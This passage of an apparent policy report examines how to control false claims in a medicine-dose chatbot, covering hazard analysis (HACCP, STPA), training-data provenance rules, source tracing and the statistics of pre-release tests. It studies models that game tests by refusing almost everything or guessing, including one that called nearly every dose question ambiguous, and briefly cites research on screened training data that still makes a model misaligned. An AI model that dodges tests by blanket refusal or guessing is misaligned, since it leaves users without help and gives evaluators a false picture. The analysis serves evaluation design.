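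The last hazard is the hardest to control by checking the answer, because the answer contains no errors. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* tested chatbots on real data from older patients. Scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot, and the answers got worse as kidney function fell and the number of medicines rose. Under the plan, the software therefore questions the user first. But some people don't know that their kidneys are failing, and the software can confirm only that they responded.

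### How far the comparison with juice holds

The first principle, hazard analysis, is hard to apply to AI models. The FDA's table of the most likely hazards for the whole juice industry has only five entries. Under the meat rule, a plant must control any hazard that a "prudent establishment" would control because it has happened before or there is a reasonable possibility that it will. A developer could apply that test to dose questions. Kousar and colleagues sorted their 230 questions into six types, including the gap between doses, the 24-hour total, several medicines at once and missing information. Those types would make a decent first list, but the questions covered adults taking two painkillers and left out children and interactions with prescription drugs. A real chatbot will get questions about all of these, and about combinations that nobody on the team has thought of. NACMCF warns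 that a plan that misses a hazard will fail however well the plant follows it.

Control points are easier to apply to AI models. A developer can send every draft answer through one check, just as a juice plant sends all its juice through the pasteurizer. Monitoring may be easier for a chatbot than for juice. Juice plants measure temperature partly because laboratory tests for microbes are slow and tend to miss low levels, whereas software can examine every answer before the user sees it. A developer can also hold back a draft as easily as a plant can hold back a batch of juice.

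The main difference from food safety is that no known step removes false claims the way heat kills the microbes in apple juice. Heat works whether or not anyone knows the microbes are there, and researchers have measured how many survive. The obvious candidates for controlling false claims each reduce some errors, leave others and sometimes add new ones.

A plan that lists retrieval as a control should also list bad retrieval as a hazard. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, reports that legal research tools that use retrieval still produced false or unsupported output at rates of up to 33%. Retrieved passages may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, or they may contradict each other. Retrieving the wrong document can also be worse than retrieving nothing. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had a model write reports on 100 sets of chest X-rays.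 Its clinical accuracy score was 0.201 from the images alone, 0.402 when it also received reports from relevant earlier cases, and 0.043 when those reports came from mismatched cases. This was an older general-purpose model reading images, so the figures won't transfer to a chatbot that answers questions about doses.

A checklist in the model's instructions is easier to add. The one that Kousar and colleagues tried cut the share of forbidden doses that GPT-5.6-terra wrongly approved from 14.9% to 5.3%. That is about a 2.8-fold reduction, while the juice rule requires a 100,000-fold reduction. The comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody has decided how large a reduction a chatbot needs. GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the 114 forbidden doses, but it got only about 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer right, apparently because it called nearly everything ambiguous.

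Ordinary software looks more promising for doses because the label's limits are just numbers, but it has trouble reading people's questions. Kousar and colleagues built a simple checker to pick out the drug, dose and time from each question and apply the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it was right on 34.2% of those. The arithmetic is easy, but people don't write "650 mg at 08:00". A better program for reading the questions would probably raise these figures, but it would put a language model back into the control. The calculator in the table would therefore either decline most questions or depend on a model to supply its inputs.

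Developers can also have models check an answer repeatedly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that a single run missed half of the detectable errors, and it recommends three runs, which cost a few cents per question. Claims on which the AI judges disagreed were more than twelve times as likely to be wrong as claims picked at random, so a firm can direct its human reviewers to those claims. Answers that had stopped changing still contained errors, and the process had needlessly rewritten some correct content. The remaining errors were mostly small shifts, such as a figure from an older guideline or the threshold for a neighbouring group of patients. The researchers find this encouraging because the model was no longer inventing clinical content. It is less reassuring for a dose chatbot, because users are unlikely to notice a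 slightly wrong number.

Further training on medical text doesn't clearly help either. Doshi compared three medically trained models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions, scoring how much harm each answer's wording could cause if the patient acted on it. All six averaged between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. Two of the medical models mentioned high-risk drugs less often than their general counterparts but made more overconfident assertions. The AI judges agreed poorly on those two categories, which weakens the evidence for this difference. In a smaller sample, Doshi also found almost no correlation between risky wording and factual error (−0.065), which suggests that a control aimed at one won't necessarily reduce the other. All six models were small, and the strongest current ones may well behave differently.

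### A limit that nobody has validated

Suppose the firm adds another critical limit, under which the chatbot may give a dose only if the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Software can read this number every time. The firm can log it, block answers rated below 8, and have a manager sign the log each week, so an inspector would find every principle in place.

But when Kousar and colleagues asked models for this kind of confidence rating, the average was only slightly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A threshold of 8 would therefore let through a large share of the wrong doses. The firm could record meeting its limit thousands of times and still have almost no evidence about whether people were getting the right dose. In a juice plant, a log showing 160°F for 6 seconds is evidence of safety only because someone has already counted the microbes that survive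 that treatment.

Food law counts validation as part of verification, but the two test different things, and a firm can do the rest of verification well without ever validating its controls. To validate the check on drafts, the firm could feed it many answers containing known errors and count how many get through. The result would hold only for errors like those in the sample, just as the 3-second limit held only for the bacteria in the study.

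The validation would also hold only for the system that the firm tested. A juice producer decides when to replace its pasteurizer, but a firm that licenses a model may find that the supplier has changed it. Newer or larger models aren't reliably safer on a given task. Moving from Qwen2.5-14B to the larger Qwen2.5-32B raised accuracy on the dose questions by about five percentage points, but it also raised wrong approvals of forbidden doses from 14.0% to 24.6%. A firm that had validated its plan with the smaller model and upgraded because the larger one had higher overall accuracy would have made its chatbot more dangerous. The juice rule's duty to revalidate after changes would be easy to write into a rule for chatbots, but complying with it could mean repeating the work several times a year.

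Another gap is that the FDA's testing rule for certain citrus juices is useful only when errors are already rare. Producers that treat the surface of the fruit instead of the juice must regularly test the finished product for harmless strains of *E. coli*, and two positives in seven consecutive tests mean that the controls are inadequate. In a well-run plant, this happens by chance only about once in 1,000 times. A chatbot firm could apply the same rule to trick questions about forbidden doses, but a model that wrongly approves 14.9% of them would fail at least two out of seven about 28% of the time even when performing as usual, if the errors are independent.

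### When every part works as designed

Some accidents don't fit the HACCP model, in which a hazard enters at one step and can be controlled at that step or a later one. Suppose a user asks the dose chatbot to approve a second dose at 2 a.m. It refuses because she took the last one too recently, and refers her to a pharmacist. Every pharmacy is closed, so she opens a new conversation and leaves out the earlier dose. The chatbot, which keeps no memory between conversations to protect privacy, asks its questions, runs its calculation and approves the dose. The check, the calculator and the privacy setting all worked as designed, and none of the five rows in the table covers what happened.

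System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is designed to find such problems. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods of hazard analysis try to predict accidents from single-component failures, while STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. The analysis can include people, their mistaken beliefs about the system, and information they never received. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues more broadly that design choices in the model alone can't make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must include the setting in which people use it.

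Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, adapt STPA to products that contain machine-learning models. The method's four steps would apply to the dose chatbot as follows.

1. List the losses that matter to anyone affected, such as an overdose. Work back to the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a loss, and turn each one into a constraint. Here, the system must never approve a dose without knowing about earlier ones.
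2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what enforces each constraint, what it acts on and what feedback it gets. The drawing includes staff and procedures as well as software.
3. Take each control action and ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short.
4. Ask why that might happen, change the controls and repeat the analysis.

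For the 2 a.m. user, the designers would use the third step to consider what happens if a refusal ends too soon. The refusal ends when she opens a new conversation, and they could then decide whether to carry refusals over for a few hours.

Hong and colleagues tried the method on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o for much of the listing. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model processed all the losses in a few minutes for under $2. Some of the hazards were far-fetched, but others were worth identifying, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions.

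Hong and colleagues then examined one control action, the decision to change the language model behind the app. Upgrading without proper analysis was unsafe, and a likely cause was that staff trusted the new version's improvements without checking how it worked with the rest of the system. Under HACCP, a model update is a reason to validate again. STPA also covers who decides to update and what might lead them to skip the validation. Using STPA, the researchers found that nothing in their own design ensured that anyone would look at the monitoring dashboard they had added, or keep looking after too many false alarms. Their remedy included automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

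This is a position paper with one worked example, so it shows that the method generates useful questions but leaves open whether it reduces errors. Of the 50 hazards, Hong and colleagues designed controls for three: poor personalization, missing monitoring and users' inability to withdraw consent. None of these is a false claim, although a hiking app can make dangerous ones. They also admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like paperwork for its own sake. A further drawback for a regulator is that STPA produces requirements and design changes but not, by itself, a number that an inspector can compare with a log.

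### Which method for which product

HACCP suits a product with a narrow job, a fixed sequence of steps and answers that someone can look up. The dose chatbot fits this description, as would a bank's chatbot that quotes the bank's own fees. Even if HACCP hasn't made food safer, a firm with such a product can at least name the main hazards, set limits and test whether the limits work.

STPA is the better choice when the danger comes from how parts, firms and people affect one another, as with a hospital assistant that reads a patient's record, proposes a dose and places the order for a nurse to confirm. It also suits systems that work through many steps on their own. As *SoK* points out, a false claim in an early step can become the basis for the next search, so errors can circulate and grow instead of moving in one direction past a checkpoint. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA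 to a safety-analysis tool built around a language model, and counts the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers.

Neither STPA nor HACCP can list everything that might go wrong with a general assistant. Its developer could use STPA for decisions that affect every answer, such as when to release an update and who handles complaints. The developer could also write HACCP plans for the few subjects where a wrong answer can injure someone and a reference answer exists. Medicine doses would be a good subject to start with, provided the assistant can recognize a question about them in the middle of a conversation about something else.

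## Records of where the data came from

Suppose the dose chatbot tells someone taking Tylenol Extra Strength that the daily limit for paracetamol is 4,000 mg, when the limit on the label is 3,000 mg. To prevent similar errors, the firm has to find out where the figure came from. It might have come from a web page in the training data, an old leaflet in the document store, or no single source. Three kinds of record could help an investigator trace it.

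An origin record lists the datasets and websites that went into the training data and when they were collected. An investigator could use it to check whether the developer collected the current label or stopped collecting before the manufacturer changed the label. If the record lists a website that publishes wrong doses, the investigator can look up which other drugs have wrong doses on that site and test the chatbot on those too.

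A change record describes what the developer did to the data after collecting it, such as filtering, labelling, translating or removing duplicates. Suppose the developer's software treated the labels for Extra Strength and Regular Strength as near-duplicates and kept only one. The mistake would show up only in the change record, because the origin record would correctly show that the developer collected both labels.

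Each time the model answers, a source log stores the retrieved passages, their versions, and the model's version. If the retrieved leaflet gave 3,000 mg and the chatbot answered 4,000, the model misused a good source. If the leaflet gave 4,000, the error was in the document store, and the firm can find everyone else whose answer drew on the same leaflet. If the search retrieved nothing, the figure probably came from training. An investigator could identify the cause from this log in a few minutes, while searching the other two records might take weeks and still leave the cause uncertain.

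### What the law requires

The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), usually known by its bill number, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026, although xAI has challenged it in court. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
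- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain
- what types of data point they contain
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
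- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

A developer can answer several of these items with yes or no. "We removed low-quality pages to improve performance" would arguably satisfy the item on cleaning, but an investigator would learn nothing from it about the missing Tylenol label.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though small firms may give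 a shorter list. They needn't disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. For licensed data, they need only state that they have it and whether it is text, images, audio or video.

The template is weaker on changes to the data. It covers how developers respected website owners' copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but expressly excludes how they selected data to make the model more capable. It also excludes documents that a system retrieves while running, unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that these documents may strongly influence a model's outputs, and invites developers to disclose them.

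Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, and its duties haven't taken effect yet. The dose chatbot would probably fall under it only if it counted as a medical device. Providers will have to manage where their data comes from and every step of its preparation, including labelling, cleaning and updating, and look for gaps and biases. The datasets must also be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's intended purpose.

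| | AB 2013 | EU template | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners, dates | Large public datasets, main scraped domains, dates | How the provider collected the data, and from where |
| Changes | Whether the developer modified the data, and why | Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | All relevant preparation |
| Sources behind an answer | Not covered | Optional | Not covered |
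| Errors in the data | Not covered | Not covered | Few as possible |
| Main audience | Public | Public | Regulators |

Article 10 is the only one of the three that addresses whether the data are true, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the Tylenol error. A dataset that contains the general limit many times and the product's own limit once is still free of errors. Article 10 also requires representative data, which might help if a regulator read the requirement as covering products as well as patients.

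None of the three requires a source log. The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but doesn't say the log must include retrieved passages. So lawmakers have concentrated on training data and mostly left firms to decide whether to keep a source log, which is the easiest record to use after a wrong dose.

### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages released in dated versions, and it does not specify a version. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". OpenAI reports that its own crawling ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. It also reports filtering the data for "quality and safety" but does not explain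 how the filters work.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, uses almost the same wording. The main differences are the dates, the amount of video and the names of the models that generated synthetic data. If GPT-5.2 gave the right limit for Extra Strength and GPT-6 Astra gave the wrong one, a reader could learn almost nothing about why by comparing the two summaries. OpenAI also states that the GPT-6 Astra summary covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a later version might come with no new information.

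Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, comes with far more. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names and links the large datasets, including a medical dataset of 25 million images with text, and points to a complete list of the pre-training datasets. It describes the filters for personal information, toxic text and websites that opted out, and links to code for preparing the data, though the code for version 1.5's text data had not yet been released. The summary is incomplete in places, since the institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and for synthetic data but gave no details of either in those sections.

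An outsider couldn't trace the Tylenol error with OpenAI's summary, because Common Crawl and "government resources" might well include the right label, the wrong label and thousands of forum posts about both. With Apertus, an outsider with enough storage could download the datasets, count the pages that give each limit, and check whether the current label was among them. That would produce a plausible explanation, but someone would still have to run experiments on the model to confirm it.

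Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method that scores these summaries on 242 checks. In January 2026 they found only five to score, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The EU could start fining developers in August. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a scoreboard that uses the same method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus 1.5 has a B+ and an A+. The two are fairly typical of what large companies and open projects publish.

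The threat of fines seems to have produced many more documents but not much more detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that most developers named Common Crawl without a version and that none listed the websites it had crawled. Blankvoort and colleagues' grades are only a rough guide to whether anyone could trace an error, because they measure how well a developer filled in the template. Bria 3.2 got an A for usefulness even though its developer had little to disclose, having trained the model only on licensed data.

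### Matching answers to training text

When a model's full training data is available, software can search it for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and isn't part of a longer match.
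2. Keep the stretches that are long and contain unusual words. The tool scores each one by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens, *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ), and keeps those with the lowest scores. It keeps one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
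5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and the whole answer.

Because comparing an answer with trillions of tokens one by one would take too long, the developers sort every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the words that follow it. The tool can then find the longest match starting at any point in the answer with a single lookup. The search took 4.46 seconds on average across 98 real conversations.

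Liu and colleagues suggest using the tool to check facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a matching training document, find the original web page and judge whether to trust it. For the Tylenol answer, an investigator might find the sentence about 4,000 mg on a page about paracetamol in general. That would suggest how the mistake arose.

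But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. A page caused the answer only if the model would have answered differently without it. The sentence about 4,000 mg probably appears on thousands of pages, and the tool displays ten of them, so the developer could delete those ten and retrain the model without changing its answer. The chatbot may also have copied the sentence from a leaflet it had just retrieved, in which case the match in the training data is a coincidence.

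OLMoTrace can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after renaming variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. Medical text could cause the same problem, since a page that says "acetaminophen" and "4 g" wouldn't match an answer that says "paracetamol" and "4,000 mg". Some developers also deliberately discourage verbatim copying. The Swiss National AI Institute trains Apertus with no prediction target for an average of one token in every 50, which helps to protect copyright but may leave a matching tool with shorter fragments to find.

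Researchers have tried to measure causes more directly. *TRAK* (2023) addresses "fact tracing", the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Its benchmark takes facts that a model gets right only after extra training on a set of abstracts, then scores each method on whether it retrieves the abstracts that express the fact. Even this test is indirect, since an abstract can express a fact without being the reason the model learned it. Influence functions, another family of methods, estimate how much each training example shifted the model's behaviour. According to Liu and colleagues, these require too much computing to use on trillions of tokens.

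### Wrong sources, missing sources and bad citations

Perfect records would still leave some false claims unexplained. A dataset with a complete history can contain an outdated dose, because recording where a page came from doesn't check whether its contents are correct. Screening the data can also miss problems. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

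Models also make claims that appear in no source. ChatGPT's false account of the Mark Walters lawsuit is probably an example. Anyone who searched the training data for it would presumably have found ordinary legal phrases from other lawsuits and nothing to correct. The search is still useful, because a developer that knows a claim has no source can work on the model or the checks around it instead of looking for a bad document.

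A source log differs from the citations that many chatbots now add to their answers. The software writes the log by recording what it gave to the model, whereas the model writes the citations as part of its answer and can get them wrong. For example, a model may state a dose from memory and cite a leaflet that gives a different dose.

AI models often cite sources that don't fully support what they say. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the responses. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its individual statements still lacked support. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) that journalists found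 serious sourcing problems in 31% of four popular assistants' answers about the news. Newer models may well cite more accurately, so a regulator would need current figures for the product in question.

A firm can catch many bad citations for doses automatically if the hazard plan's check on drafts also blocks any answer whose figure doesn't appear in the source it cites. The check couldn't catch an answer that accurately cites the wrong leaflet. A link to an official-looking document may even make that error more dangerous, because it gives the user more reason to trust the answer.

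### Public records or records for regulators

Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, because choosing, filtering and mixing data is a large part of what makes one model better than another, and a competitor could copy a detailed change record. The European Commission drew up its template with this in mind, so developers can withhold the exact mix and say little about licensed data. Open Future (2024), which campaigns for openness in digital policy, accepts that developers can't share all their training data but argues that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse for withholding information about it.

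Publishing origin records seems right. The version of Common Crawl and a list of the main domains would reveal fairly little about how a developer trains its models, and the developer presumably has both on file. Publishing them would let people outside government look for problems. A pharmacist might recognize a website notorious for bad advice that an official reading the same list could easily miss. The case for publishing change records is weaker, because they are more commercially sensitive and few members of the public could use them.

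Regulators can already ask for more than the public sees. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they cleaned and selected it, and to hand it over on request. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Confidential records help with false claims only if the regulator asks about false claims, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. The Commission has also said that the AI Office, when supervising the public summaries, won't check whether a developer used any particular work.

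A regulator could get much of the benefit of open training data without making developers publish it. Liu and colleagues note that any developer can run OLMoTrace on its own training data. Their version used one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of storage, which is a trivial expense for a company that trains large models, although a bigger dataset would need more. A regulator could send the developer a list of false claims that users had reported and require it to return the matching documents and the filters it had applied to them. The developer would keep its data mix secret, but the regulator would have to trust it to search everything or send someone to watch.

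Source logs need different treatment because they contain people's questions about their own health. The firm should keep them for a limited time and show them only to a regulator investigating an error or to the user concerned. The logs are easy to produce because the software already has the passages when it writes the answer. For a product like the dose chatbot, requiring the firm to keep them would probably do more to explain false claims than either of the public summaries that California and the EU now require.

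## Tests a model must pass before release

A source log helps a firm explain a wrong dose after somebody has received it. An evaluation gate, which is a test with a pass mark that a model must meet before release, is supposed to keep a chatbot away from the public while it still gives too many wrong doses. Whoever designs a gate has six things to decide. For the dose chatbot, the decisions might look like this:

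1. **Uses covered.** Typed questions from adults about over-the-counter painkillers. The chatbot must decline questions about children or prescription drugs until it passes a separate test on them.
2. **Questions.** A random sample of what people actually ask, plus a separate set of hard questions, such as requests to approve forbidden doses.
3. **Grader.** Software compares each dose with the product's label, and a pharmacist reads whatever the software flags.
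4. **Pass mark.** No more than 2% of the chatbot's claims may be false.
5. **Who decides.** The firm, an outside laboratory or a regulator.
6. **Failure.** The firm fixes the chatbot and tries again, releases it for fewer uses, or publishes the result and releases it anyway.

A pass mark such as a 2% limit means very little until the test's designer has settled how many claims to check and how good the grader is.

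### What 12 errors in 1,000 can show

Suppose testers check 1,000 claims and find 12 false ones. The measured false-claim rate is 1.2%, which looks comfortably below 2%. But another 1,000 claims would probably contain a different number of errors, so the testers need a range for the true rate. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

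Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of claims, and *z* is 1.96. For 12 false claims in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%, so the true rate could be slightly above the 2% limit. A regulator that wants the whole interval below the limit could accept 11 false claims in 1,000 but not 12.

Under that rule, a good chatbot with a true rate of 1.2% would fail more than half the time because of bad luck in the sample. If the testers checked 5,000 claims instead, the same chatbot would pass about 99% of the time. So a careful developer has as much reason as the regulator to want a large test.

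A perfect score is also weak evidence if the sample is small. If 1% of a model's claims are false, the chance that *n* claims in a row are true is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 claims. It therefore takes about 300 claims without an error to show that the false-claim rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A demonstration with 20 flawless answers is compatible with a false-claim rate of nearly 14%.

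All these figures assume that errors are independent, and they often aren't. One outdated leaflet can cause errors in every answer about a product. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of easy questions, reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between a model's failures on different versions of the same question. With four versions of each question and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 625 independent ones.

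### When the grader is wrong

Paying pharmacists to read thousands of answers after every update would be expensive, so developers often have a language model do the grading. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's claims are false, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it would flag 90 of the 100 false ones and 198 of the 9,900 true ones. That is 288 claims, or 2.88%, so a chatbot with an actual error rate of 1% would appear to exceed the 2% limit.

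Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader makes each mistake. Let *p* be the true rate, *r* the reported rate, *s* the share of false claims that the grader catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Then

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

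The correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the grader flags 2.5% of true claims, the same report of 2.88% implies an actual rate of 0.4%, and if it flags 1.5%, the actual rate is about 1.6%. To estimate *f* to within half a percentage point, someone would have to run about 3,000 claims known to be true through the grader. The value of *f* might also change with the next model, because its true claims may be worded differently.

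Having a pharmacist read only the flagged claims is cheaper. More than two-thirds of them are true, and removing those leaves 90 false claims. Dividing by *s*, which is 0.9 here, accounts for the false claims the grader missed and gives 100 again. The testers still need to know *s*, but a small error in *s* distorts the estimate much less than a small error in *f*.

Kelly and colleagues used one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade 58,752 answers from 18 models. They then had a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers marked wrong, and it classed about 3% of them as possibly right or defensible. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the review didn't cover answers marked right. For medicine doses, marking a wrong answer right is the more dangerous mistake.

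### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to make things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even when *p* is tiny.

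Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used this kind of marking and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded scale, but its rubric might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes a made-up detail. They ask readers to imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The second scores higher on nearly every leaderboard, so a developer who wants a high ranking will build that one.

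Developers can't eliminate the errors by cleaning the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will still get some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The maximum dose on an obscure product's label may well be similar. The proof does not cover later training, when a developer can teach the model to abstain, and the scoring matters at that stage.

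Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence *p* that it is right can expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. If the designer wants answering to pay only above some confidence *t*, the penalty must therefore be

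*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 (the paper gives 2, evidently an error) and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. Ordinary scoring corresponds to *t* = 0.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold *t*. Otherwise, developers will disagree about how cautious a model should be, and the test will favour whichever model happens to match its hidden penalty. They think the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but call this impractical because that harm varies so much between uses. This objection is weaker for a product with only one use. A regulator could decide that the dose chatbot should approve a dose only when it is at least 99% likely to be right, and deduct 99 points for each wrong approval.

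Such a penalty gives developers a reason to build models that can estimate how likely they are to be wrong, but no method for doing so. In the painkiller study, the models' confidence ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so those models couldn't apply a 99% threshold however heavy the penalty.

### Passing by refusing

If a release test limits only false claims, a model can easily pass it by making fewer claims. The table shows four hypothetical chatbots, each asked the same 1,000 questions about doses. Every question has a definite answer, and every answer a chatbot gives makes one claim.

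| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | False-claim rate | Points with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 5.0% | 500 |
| Declines when unsure | 900 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 1.1% | 810 |
| Answers only the easiest | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | No claims | 0 |

An ordinary accuracy test would favour the first chatbot, which gives 50 wrong doses. A 2% limit on false claims would block it, but would allow the third, which is nearly useless, and presumably the fourth, which makes no claims. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never makes things up because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. GPT-5.4-mini came fairly close to this on Kousar and colleagues' questions by calling nearly everything ambiguous.

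The penalty score ranks the four chatbots sensibly, but a regulator shouldn't rely on a single total. With a pass mark of 400 points, the first chatbot would pass because its 950 right answers outweigh its 50 wrong ones, even though the right answers other people received don't help someone who takes a double dose.

The release test for the dose chatbot therefore needs at least two limits, one on false claims and one on refusals to answer questions it should answer. It also needs questions the chatbot should decline, such as those that leave out the time of the last dose. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because all of their questions are harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of its attempts, but those refusals lowered its main reliability score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

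### Right once and right every time

Most of the models that Kousar and colleagues tested were small, while *Humanity's First Exam* covers the strongest models on the market as of November 2026. It measures factual accuracy only indirectly, since most of its questions test perception or reasoning. Only three of its 136 question groups are in a category that tests whether a model recognizes that something never happened or doesn't exist. It is useful for designing a release test mainly because it shows how much a score depends on asking more than once.

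The benchmark has 544 questions, in groups of four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on all four versions four times each, which takes 16 right answers. The average for those five models fell to 85.8%.

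| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

A question that a model gets right on five of its six tries shows why the second column falls so fast. The model's single-try score is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries avoid the wrong one, so its score for being right four times is 33%. Kelly and colleagues then multiply the scores for the four versions together.

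A model can lose points by getting a question wrong every time or only occasionally. Averaged over the 18 models, each kind of error accounted for about half of the lost points. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were nearly all consistent, since it scored 97.5% for answering the same question correctly four times, almost the same as for answering it correctly once. If the dose chatbot always gets one product wrong, everyone who asks about that product is at risk, but the firm's testers can find the fault and block those answers. Occasional errors are harder to find, and testers who ask each question once will miss many of them.

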